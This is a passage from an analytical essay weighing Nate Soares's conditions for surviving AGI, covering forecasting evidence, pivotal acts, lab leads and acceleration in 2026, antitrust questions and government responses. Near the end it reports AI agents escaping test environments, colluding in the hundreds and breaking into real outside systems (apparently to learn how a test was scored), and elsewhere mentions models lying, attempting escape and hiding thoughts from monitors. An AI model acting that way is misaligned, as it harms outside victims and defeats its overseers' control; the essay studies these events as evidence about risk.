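People could estimate each step and multiply instead of judging the whole by feel, but there is little evidence on whether this makes forecasts more accurate. In *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* (2024), the pseudonymous writer niplav discusses some of it, drawing on a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues. The review found only a few studies comparing forecasts built from parts with forecasts of the whole. Most of the successes involved time series, where forecasters estimated components such as the trend and the seasonal pattern separately, which is a very different task from multiplying the probabilities of events. Lawrence and colleagues also cited a warning that breaking up a question can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar or harder to judge than the whole. This could well apply to some of Soares's conditions, such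 as whether a bureaucracy under pressure would recognise a fake alignment solution.

niplav then ran a small test with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. It answered 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, once by giving a probability directly and once by listing necessary conditions, estimating each given the earlier ones, and multiplying. On a logarithmic score, where values closer to zero are better, the direct forecasts got −0.439 and the multiplied ones −0.206. niplav had put a 75% chance on the direct forecasts doing better. Afterwards, niplav's best guess was that multiplying does push probabilities too close to zero, but that listing the conditions makes the forecaster think more carefully, which more than makes up for it.

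The test does not separate these two effects. When GPT-4 answered directly, it was told to give only a number, so the multiplied forecasts may have been better simply because the model could reason before answering. And if most of the events did not happen, a method that pushes probabilities towards zero would score better for that reason alone. A larger test with much better forecasters would now be easy to run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several AI systems probably now match superforecasters on the institute's standard set of questions.

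From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute also developed conditional trees, which break AI risk into questions about earlier events whose answers would change a person's estimate of the final risk. These trees can show two people which events to watch to settle a disagreement, without requiring them to trust the result of multiplying many probabilities.

### Superforecasters and reviewers on Carlsmith's premises

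The closest thing to a test on AI risk is Good Judgment's survey of superforecasters about Carlsmith's six premises. Their direct estimate (1%) was five times the product of their median answers (0.2%). They answered alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform before giving final answers in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports that the survey also described the multiple-stage fallacy and asked forecasters whether their direct estimate differed from the product of their answers. That question may have prompted some to adjust their answers, so the fivefold gap can't be attributed only to breaking the outcome into steps.

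When Good Judgment asked about the risk in a different way, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, twelve times the product of the six premises' probabilities. The later deadline, 2200 instead of 2070, accounts for some of the difference, but probably not all. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that Carlsmith's APS systems would be feasible by 2070, twice their figure for AGI. Carlsmith noted that the two definitions differ, but was unsure whether they differ enough to justify such a large gap.

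Twelve people, including philosophers and AI researchers, had earlier reviewed Carlsmith's report. Their overall estimates of catastrophe by 2070 ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. Most of these estimates can't be used to check the method. Nine reviewers gave all six probabilities, and eight of them gave an overall figure within a percentage point of the product, so they probably just multiplied. The exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about forecasting and AI. His probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He had raised concerns about the multiple-stage fallacy, though he may also have been counting catastrophes that Carlsmith's premises leave out.

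The reviewers' figures are also evidence that beliefs about AI affect estimates far more than the format does. The highest of their nine products is about two million times the lowest, whereas the products would cluster around 1/64, or 1.6%, if six steps pushed everyone towards probabilities near 50%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave a 0.1% chance that alignment would be much harder, as Carlsmith's third premise requires, while Kokotajlo gave 75%. By comparison, switching from a product to a direct estimate raised Kokotajlo's answer by a factor of 1.5 and the superforecasters' by a factor of five.

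### How well have superforecasters predicted AI?

Superforecasters got their name in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran in the 2010s. They were the top 2% of participants (Kokotajlo, 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). Most of the questions concerned events within about a year, so the tournament provides little evidence about their skill at forecasting decades ahead.

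Forecasters' record on AI progress is poor so far. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts estimated and debated the chances of various catastrophes. Both groups also answered questions about AI benchmarks and underestimated progress on them, superforecasters by more. For example, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

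This is a good reason to distrust their 40% chance of AGI by 2070, but raising that figure cannot bring their estimate of catastrophe close to Soares's. Even if AGI by 2070 were certain, their answer to the follow-up question would imply only a 6% chance of catastrophe by 2200. They are optimistic mostly because they doubt the later premises, about damage and loss of control. Someone can badly underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right about those premises, though the mistake should make them less confident that people would have time to respond.

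It is also unclear how hard superforecasters have thought about the arguments. Carlsmith compared his disagreement with them to one in the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters also gave lower estimates of extinction risks than many of the experts. That disagreement persisted after they debated it. But a participant replied to Carlsmith that most superforecasters there had not engaged deeply with the arguments, and that in at least one subgroup "barely any arguing happened".

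## Why would survival need a plan for the first AGI, and enough time to carry it out?

Even if a careful group aligns its AGI, others can still build a lethal system later. This is why Soares's first three conditions are a deployment strategy, a leading organisation that accepts it, and enough time to carry it out.

### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky set out the reasoning in 2022. A developer can keep its AI weak enough to be harmless, but this does not stop a less careful developer from building something stronger six months later. (His stock example of the less careful developer was Facebook's AI research group.) The necessary chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps improving, so he expected five more groups to become able to destroy the world within two years of the first. If each of the five had, say, an independent 80% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all of them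 would avoid it is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

and it would keep falling as more groups joined them.

He concluded that someone would have to use an early AGI for a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops everyone else from building an unaligned one. His usual example was burning all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He did not recommend doing this. He chose it as a mild overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would take, and because he thought every real candidate was politically unmentionable.

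A plan of this kind works only if people can align a system strong enough to carry it out. In symbols, let p be the lowest level of ability at which an AI could perform a pivotal act, and a the highest level at which people could align one. Soares's requirement that a strategy exist then becomes

p ≤ a.

Yudkowsky thought that p was well above a. He argued that if a harmless AI could do the job, people could probably do it today without AI, and they can't, because their opponents are about as capable as they are. The group therefore needs a system that can do things its makers could not work out themselves. A system able to hunt down every GPU would have to build and direct microscopic machines in the open world, and it could use the same skills to kill everyone. Its makers could not learn to align it by trial and error at that level, because the first serious failure would kill everyone.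 They would have to hope that good behaviour in weaker systems carried over to the stronger one.

His argument about weak systems seems too quick. A million copies of an AI no cleverer than a good engineer could do things people cannot do now, just by doing far more work. Supervising them all might be hard even if each copy were fairly easy to supervise. It matters whether AI becomes decisively useful before it becomes too dangerous to trust, and a smooth rise in ability would not guarantee that order.

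### Critch's objection to planning one

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agreed that no weak system could perform a pivotal act, but he thought that even intending to perform one would do harm. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) argued that a lab planning to burn the world's GPUs would frighten other labs into racing to carry out a pivotal act of their own. The lab would also have to hire people willing to violate property laws and state borders, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with a copy of the AGI and use it against the company.

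Critch also thought advocates of pivotal acts were wrong to assume the developer must do everything itself. Well before AGI, a company will probably have surprising abilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation. He accepted that humanity might need some way of destroying hardware in an emergency, but he did not want AI developers to prepare it.

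His alternative was a "pivotal process", in which many companies and states each make part of the change. As an example, he imagined an "AI immune system" made up of a far more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Different institutions could design the devices, build them and install them in different countries.

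Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this was just as frightening once someone filled in the details. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He had talked of burning GPUs in order "to be frank about these things being scary". His questions are a fair criticism of the example, but they don't answer Critch's point about how other labs would react to the plan. Critch claimed only that it was safer and more practical to aim for a pivotal process, not that humanity would manage one.

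Another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, pressed Critch on practicality in a discussion under *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*. Wentworth thought that one group acting alone was "multiple orders of magnitude" more likely to succeed than all the major governments acting together, even allowing for the hostility that acting alone would provoke. Critch answered that nobody can judge the act apart from the years of intention leading up to it.

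A sceptic in the same discussion asked what the lab would do the day after it melted the GPUs. Every government would be its enemy, and countries would rebuild their chip factories. To prevent that, the lab would need an AI that could defeat every army, and would probably have to become a world government or control the existing ones. Building an AI that could do all this safely might be nearly as hard as building a fully aligned one, although a pivotal act was supposed to require less than full alignment. Wentworth conceded that melting the GPUs once would not be enough. He suggested AI-written propaganda, or long-lived microscopic machines that destroy GPUs and do little else, but said he did not mean these as realistic proposals.

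This exchange makes a pivotal act look harder, but that weakens the case of Soares's optimistic critics only if survival requires one. In 2022 Critch was relieved that no successful AI company seemed to be planning a pivotal act. If a pivotal act is the only strategy that works, the lack of such plans means that no leading organisation has accepted a workable strategy, so one of Soares's conditions has failed.

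### Can many smaller steps do the same job?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, thought the whole idea of a pivotal act was misguided. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) named three ways aligned AI could reduce the danger without such an act. It could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up what he called "free energy", the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

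A simple model shows how such steps could add up. Suppose a dangerous period lasts ten years, with a 20% chance of ruin each year. The chance of surviving it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If various uses of AI halve both the yearly risk and the length of the period, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Together, these steps make survival more than five times as likely, even though no single step ends the danger.

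Yudkowsky would reject the model's assumption that modest measures can halve the yearly risk. If nearly every sufficiently strong AI is lethal, and many groups are on course to build one, better research and warnings may only change when disaster happens. Christiano, by contrast, expected AI to be very useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. He thought that any AI able to double the pace of AI research could also greatly speed up alignment research, though he granted that this would not eliminate the problem.

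Christiano also objected to the politics of pivotal acts. He argued that a lab powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could dictate anything else it liked, and that governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. Ordinary policy change on this scale would be historically unusual, but Christiano gave it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gave survival. They disagreed about how governments behave, though Christiano was not optimistic about that either. He called "don't build powerful AI systems" a difficult policy, the kind on which countries have often failed to cooperate, and the response to COVID-19 had lowered his confidence that humanity would rise to the challenge.

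If Christiano is right, Soares's requirement for a deployment strategy is easier to meet, because the strategy could consist of many partial measures by many organisations. But alignment research, demonstrations and new policies would still take months or years to have an effect, and a careless developer could build a lethal system in the meantime.

### How a careful team loses its lead

In July 2017 Soares wrote a list for Nick Beckstead, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, of discoveries that could make a leading team lose its advantage. It appeared in 2022 as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. Soares imagined a group called DeepAI that has pushed towards AGI as fast as it reasonably can, using large neural networks. Its system is not yet superintelligent or dangerous in its own right, but if the group were reckless, the system could be improving itself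 without limit within a year. Soares listed 17 kinds of problem that could force the team to stop and redesign, recode or retrain large parts of the system.

In the first item on the list, the team wants an alarm that goes off whenever the system has a kind of thought they have ruled out, so they need to recognise that thought inside the network. But the thought may arise from interactions between many scattered parts, which leaves no single place to attach a detector. Or the system may change its internal language faster than the team's tools can follow. When the engineers try to add the alarm by hand, they break a distant part of the system that relied on the old behaviour. After several such failures, they decide that they cannot safely continue until the parts are more separate. They can separate the parts by hand or retrain the whole system to be more modular, and Soares expected either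 to take many months.

Another problem appears when the team prepares to use the system. Their plan requires putting it where hostile people will try to seize it or shut it down, and they find that outsiders can easily trick it, blackmail it or get it to reveal its secrets. Soares allowed many more months for hardening it against such attacks. The team may also realise that their plan depends on detailed psychological modelling of people, which they cannot make safe in the time they have. They must then choose a different pivotal act and redesign and retrain the system for it. A group that settles on a workable deployment strategy early therefore needs a shorter lead than one that discovers halfway through that its strategy won't work.

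Three redesigns of four months each would add a year. If each of the 17 problems had an independent 20% chance of occurring, the team should expect about three and a half of them, or nearly 14 months of delay, and would have only a 2% chance of avoiding them all. That calculation probably overstates the delay from the listed problems, because many of them have the same source. For example, an opaque system causes trouble with alarms, debugging and tracking what the system is working on, and a single redesign might fix all three.

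Soares called the list narrow and warned against taking it as representative. He thought the real difficulty would come earlier and be more embarrassing, with the team's crude tools showing that the system wanted to kill everyone and nobody knowing how to change that. If the team trained the system to stop showing such thoughts, it might learn to have them where the tools could not detect them. Extra months would help only if the team had some idea of how to use them.

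AI developers have already had to stop for safety reasons, though on a smaller scale. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents had again escaped a secure test environment.

An introduction to the 2022 version concludes that humanity needs a highly safety-conscious group that can reach AGI more than a year ahead of others and keep its methods from leaking. In his third condition, Soares wrote that the lead would very likely have to be several years, unless all the developers were cautious and avoided pressuring one another. He contrasted having three years to work out alignment after reaching AGI with having six months.

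### How large are the leads in 2026?

No company is close to being alone at the frontier, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer models near it. The best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind the strongest public ones. Leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead over open-weight developers is probably longer than public releases suggest. Even so, a gap of some months is much less than several years.

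The pace of progress affects how much a lead is worth. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks inside Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

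The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic was pulling away from its rivals, but METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

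Most of the evidence for these conclusions is secret. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, and that the company said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. A company trying to preserve a lead would do this, and Soares asks for it in his list. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how much time anyone has.

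Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, tried to work out what a doubling implies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats progress as the product of better methods and more computing power. Suppose that methods used to contribute growth at a rate m and computing power at a rate c. If c stays the same and the total doubles, methods must now contribute 2m + c, which is

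2 + c/m

times their old rate. This is 3 if the two used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if methods contributed twice as much. Cotra rounded the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty. She then assumed that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods. On that assumption labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, so by 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brought her rough estimate to 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12. The estimate is sensitive to her assumptions, and self-reports are weak support for it, but it suggests that AI is already doing a great deal of the research.

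Faster progress can shorten a lead or lengthen it. Suppose a rival is six months behind at the old pace. If both developers double their speed, the rival reaches the leader's present level in three months. If only the leader does, it makes two years' worth of progress in one year, and its lead grows to 18 months at the rival's pace. So a developer whose AI speeds up its own research could gain the lead that Soares wanted. But there is little sign that only one company is speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate fits what both OpenAI and Anthropic have been saying, and that METR had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

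A shorter lead would do less harm if alignment work sped up proportionally, so that three months could allow as much of it as six months used to. Christiano predicted something like this, and in 2026 AI seems to have reached the point he described, where it doubles the pace of progress. But METR measured AI abilities, so its figure does not show whether alignment research has kept up. Some of the delays on Soares's list also involve retraining a large system, which depends heavily on computing power and may not get much faster when researchers work faster.

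Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this situation, which is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. Anthropic said on 10 November 2026 that it had, citing what it expected from future models more than what it had observed. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company's August report that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

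Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Many things could slow the acceleration. If nothing did, a team with a year's lead would have to spend nearly all of that year paused, while its own AI made it easier every month to continue.

A single dominant developer would bring its own dangers. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, points out that restricting access to frontier models lowers some risks but raises others, including the concentration of power. Soares set that problem aside by leaving misuse out of his estimate. Someone who trusts the likely winner less than he did has reason to prefer restraint among several developers.

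### Restraint among rivals, and the lawsuit over it

Because several companies are near the frontier, meeting Soares's requirement for time now depends mostly on whether they can avoid pressuring one another to move faster. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that on 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

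Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. They allege that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They argue that rivals may not agree among themselves to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but they do not object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

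The plaintiffs' distinction conflicts with Soares's reasoning. A company that slows down alone gives up its lead to competitors who may be less careful, and the employees' statement describes the resulting pressure to keep going. An agreement removes some of that pressure, but antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to offer customers less. The suit's claims are only allegations, and public statements of support are not yet a binding agreement. Even an unsuccessful suit, though, could make company lawyers wary of the detailed talks that real restraint would need.

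Amodei had foreseen this difficulty and asked the US government to mediate, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies, because they could use the exemption to collude and stifle competition.

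An agreement among the four companies would also leave out the Chinese developers of open-weight models. If those developers are only months behind, the American companies could pause for only months before losing their lead, unless the Chinese developers joined the pause or governments arranged a wider halt.

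## Would governments help, and would a warning change what they do?

Soares's fourth condition is only that governments avoid flailing in a way that stops someone else from saving the world. His examples of flailing come from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the US federal government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned citizens not to use such equipment. A government could make a similar mistake with AI by using antitrust law to break up a company that was about to succeed at alignment.

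Many people who are less pessimistic than Soares expect a warning shot to frighten governments into restraining all the developers at once, which no company can do by itself. Soares called this wishful thinking in July 2022 and explained why in a separate post that October.

### The pandemic as a practice run

In early 2021 Soares had advised people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, to put everything they could into getting governments to handle biological risks sensibly. He saw this as practice for AI. COVID had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, so if any warning shot could make governments act, this one should have. One response he had in mind was a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists study pathogens by making them more dangerous, for instance by helping them spread. Critics fear that an altered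 pathogen could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic.

Soares argued that such a ban should be far easier to achieve than restraint on AI. Governments often fund the research themselves, and he described its backers as half a dozen researchers who think it is cool and might be helpful. AI companies, by contrast, stand to make enormous amounts of money. The danger from AI is also more abstract than the danger from a virus, especially just after a pandemic. Yet by October 2022 no global ban was in sight, the US government was still funding the research, and Soares judged that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". He concluded that if the world could not ban this research after a pandemic, it would not restrain AI after an AI accident.

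Soares had already framed this as a bet in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, asking whether anyone would conclusively stop gain-of-function research worldwide, or build and maintain the machinery for producing vaccines quickly. His answer was "lol no. Not even close." Carlsmith found the gain-of-function example fairly compelling.

The October post discusses two reasons to stay hopeful. The first is that AI might need only small and imprecise help from governments, a view Soares said he didn't really understand. The second is that governments listen to senior people, and advisers who worry about these risks will be more senior in twenty years. Soares had some sympathy for this view, but thought its supporters had to explain why the voices of reason would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021. He also accepted that someone could reasonably say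 government help was never needed. He was criticizing people who think it is needed and simply trust a warning shot to produce it.

### Failing at an easy task and managing a hard one

Kokotajlo replied that he had heard only one viable counterargument, which is that governments are big, diverse and strange, so one can fail at an easy task and still succeed at a harder one. COVID is a single example, and he suggested that this leaves perhaps a 10% chance that governments will behave sanely on AGI.

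That is enough to weaken the comparison with COVID but not to overturn Soares's estimate. Suppose survival is 5% likely if governments respond badly and 50% likely if they respond well. With a 10% chance of a good response, the chance of survival is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095,

and ruin is still more than 90% likely. With a 30% chance of a good response, survival rises to 18.5%. An optimist therefore needs positive evidence that governments would do well, beyond doubts about how much COVID proves.

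Commenters on the post suggested several examples. Governments have phased out CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and destroyed most of the world's chemical weapons under verification. But one commenter recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. Manufacturers could replace CFCs fairly easily, and chemical weapons had proved of little use in wars between major powers.

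Nuclear non-proliferation is a better example, because a state has much more to gain from a nuclear weapon than from gain-of-function research, yet few states have one. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the weapons spreading, and could put pressure on the smaller countries they protected. Yudkowsky has pointed out other reasons why nuclear weapons are easier to control than AI. Not every country can mine uranium, and nuclear bombs did not "produce streams of gold" for whoever built bigger ones.

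These cases support Kokotajlo's claim that difficulty alone does not determine what governments manage to do. Sandberg's rule implies that gain-of-function research should have been among the easiest things to ban. Governments left it alone but limited the spread of a weapon that many states wanted, so other factors must matter, such as whether officials see a threat to national security. The pandemic is therefore a poor guide to whether governments will succeed or fail with AI. Sandberg's rule still suggests that AI will be hard to restrain, because a great many people want it.

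Another critic thought Soares had first assumed that governments act rationally, then despaired on finding that they don't. This critic pointed to strong government responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Y2K computer bug, asteroids, and the weapons left over from the Soviet Union. A defender of the post answered that AGI is harder than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. The defender added that campaigners had not got governments to meet even their usual standard on biological risk.

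People who had worked on pandemic policy disagreed about that record too. In the United States, a plan to spend about $30 billion on pandemic preparedness was dropped from President Biden's main domestic bill before it passed. A British participant came away from the pandemic thinking that influencing policy was easy and neglected. Soares's evidence was mostly American, so part of what he concluded about civilisation may apply only to the US government.

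Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, and at least one other commenter made a different objection. Soares had assumed that a warning shot is useful only if it changes what governments do, but it could also convince AI researchers that the danger is real, bring more people into alignment work, and help those already inside the companies get particular safety techniques adopted. Someone else suggested that the leading labs might agree to slow down, which could gain a couple of years. Such a warning would help with the conditions about alignment research and company culture even if every government ignored it. But it would not solve the technical problem, and companies that become more careful would still face competitors who may not.

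### A disaster of the right size

Carlsmith thought the response would depend on how bad the warning was. He imagined an AI that crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon, but kills only 50 million. Humanity regains control through extreme measures such as turning off the whole internet and destroying large numbers of computers. He could readily imagine a worldwide backlash after that, with bans on research and states threatening to bomb any country that built a big enough computing cluster. He did not expect people to conclude that the AI had failed for lack of intelligence and that they should build a smarter one.

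He also pointed to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which did far less harm but still provoked strong reactions against nuclear power. He thinks incompetence can sometimes help, because people who are suspicious of a strange technology may overreact to a small accident. Soares's comparison with COVID leaves out this kind of backlash. There was no virus industry for the public to turn against, but people could turn against the handful of famous AI companies.

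Soares granted that Carlsmith's scenario might be enough to change minds, but he predicted that it would not happen. It requires an AI that can kill 50 million people but not everyone, and he expected systems to pass through that range quickly. By analogy, he said, a million hours of work by fourteen-year-olds might be useful for some task where a million hours by six-year-olds would be useless. He suggested that if researchers spend years getting AI from the level of a rat to that of a monkey, they might then pass the important threshold in a weekend.

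How long AI stays in the range makes a large difference. Suppose that while it is there, each month brings a 5% chance of a disaster nobody could ignore. If AI spends 18 months in the range, the chance of at least one such disaster is

1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.60.

If it spends only four months there, the chance is 19%. Carlsmith had some sympathy for Soares here. He was considering a higher probability for his fifth premise, total disempowerment, because when AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it may often be able to do much more. But an AI can frighten humanity without being close to defeating it, as Three Mile Island shows. The narrow-target argument works against very large warnings, so Soares has to rely on COVID for the claim that people would waste smaller ones.

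### Warnings that are hard to read

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their view in August 2025 in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They were less sure than Soares had been that governments would do nothing, and put more emphasis on how unclear the warnings would be. AI systems had already lied to their makers and tried to escape in laboratory tests. Around 2010, people said the world would surely take notice of such things. Yudkowsky and Soares say it mostly did not, because the systems did them only some of the time, in contrived settings, and might have been playing a role. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so they thought there might never be an event that was both alarming and harmless enough to learn from. Each escape attempt would be a little more competent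 than the last, and by then people would be used to hearing about them.

They also argued that any clear disaster would almost have to come from a fairly weak AI, since a superintelligence would not leave survivors a chance to respond. People could then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, the companies might say the real danger was bad people, and that they needed to quickly build AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had first tricked the AI into helping, the companies might say a more intelligent one would have seen through the trick.

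This account is somewhat hard to refute. If governments ignore an incident, that confirms the account, and if they respond well, Yudkowsky and Soares can say that people must already have been worried about superintelligence. They do say this, and they draw practical advice from it. They cite the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September, which people based mainly in Afghanistan had organised. Some officials already wanted to topple the Iraqi government and used the shock to do it. They think a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, if people in governments around the world had prepared for one.

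### Gain-of-function research since 2024

Soares's comparison can now be checked against four more years of policy. Campaigners may have achieved almost nothing by 2022, but the United States has since restricted gain-of-function research twice. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that the Biden administration brought more experiments under special review in May 2024. The reasons included COVID and concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan. The rules were narrower than those proposed the year before.

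In May 2025 President Trump signed an order that defined dangerous gain-of-function research more broadly and promised new restrictions within months. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without any new restrictions, and there were signs that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, was still paying for risky virus research. A month earlier, Yudkowsky and Soares had written that such research continued "largely unfettered" around the world, though they noted that the United States seemed inclined to stop paying for it.

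The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, prohibits federal funding for work that is likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. The seven include making a pathogen easier to transmit, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating one that has died out. An independent body must review borderline projects, and scientists who fail to report that their work has crossed the line can lose federal funding for up to five years. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

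The ban has large gaps. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law, so privately funded laboratories may continue. For other countries, the policy only "encourages" a halt. Agencies have 180 days, until January 2027, to write the detailed rules, although CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the planned start. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the projects NIH paused in June 2025 stay suspended until the rules and review bodies are ready.

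Little has changed internationally. Patnaik (2026), in *Beyond Fauci*, described oversight in November as still "overwhelmingly national and fragmented". Countries were then finishing a round of World Health Organization talks on sharing pathogens, and had not yet decided what the agreement would say about biosecurity.

Soares has therefore won the bet as he worded it, because nobody has stopped the research conclusively and worldwide. He was too pessimistic about the United States, which has acted through public funding, the method he thought easiest, though it took more than six years from the start of the pandemic. The ban also fits a hope he had some sympathy for, that governments act once the right people are senior enough. Jay Bhattacharya had promised stronger oversight at his confirmation hearing and was running NIH when the ban came. Yudkowsky and Soares had worried that the issue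 was now too political to fix, but politics may have helped to get the ban through, while creating some risk that a later administration will undo it.

The test itself also has a problem, because Soares treats a ban as the obviously sane policy and many scientists disagree. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, warned in a statement quoted by CIDRAP that shutting down the research covered by the policy would make it harder for the country to deal with infectious diseases and future outbreaks. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told Science that agencies could make the policy anything from "too permissive to too restrictive", in a report excerpted as SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. When experts are divided about a policy, a government's slowness to adopt it is weaker evidence of incompetence. Experts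 are also divided about AI, so the two cases may be alike in this way too.

### The break-ins of 2026

Some warnings have since come from AI itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored.

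Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during similar tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

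These incidents are about as ambiguous as Yudkowsky and Soares predicted. They can be read as hundreds of AI agents cooperating against their makers' wishes, or as test software that somebody failed to contain properly. But the victims were real organisations, which makes the incidents harder to dismiss as laboratory curiosities. The harm was tiny compared with Carlsmith's 50 million deaths, so the incidents can show how people respond to a small and confusing warning, but not how they would respond to a huge one.

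Companies reacted first, much as Hubinger had suggested they might. OpenAI paused training for a second time after another escape, and by mid-September the heads of four leading developers had publicly backed cooperation on slowing down. In the 2022 discussion, one participant had cited a prediction market that gave a 7% chance of some prominent event making mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. That now looks too low, although it is hard to know how much of the change came from the break-ins rather than the speed of progress. The change in attitude did not slow the work much. METR estimates that in October, after all these disclosures, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

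### What governments have done so far

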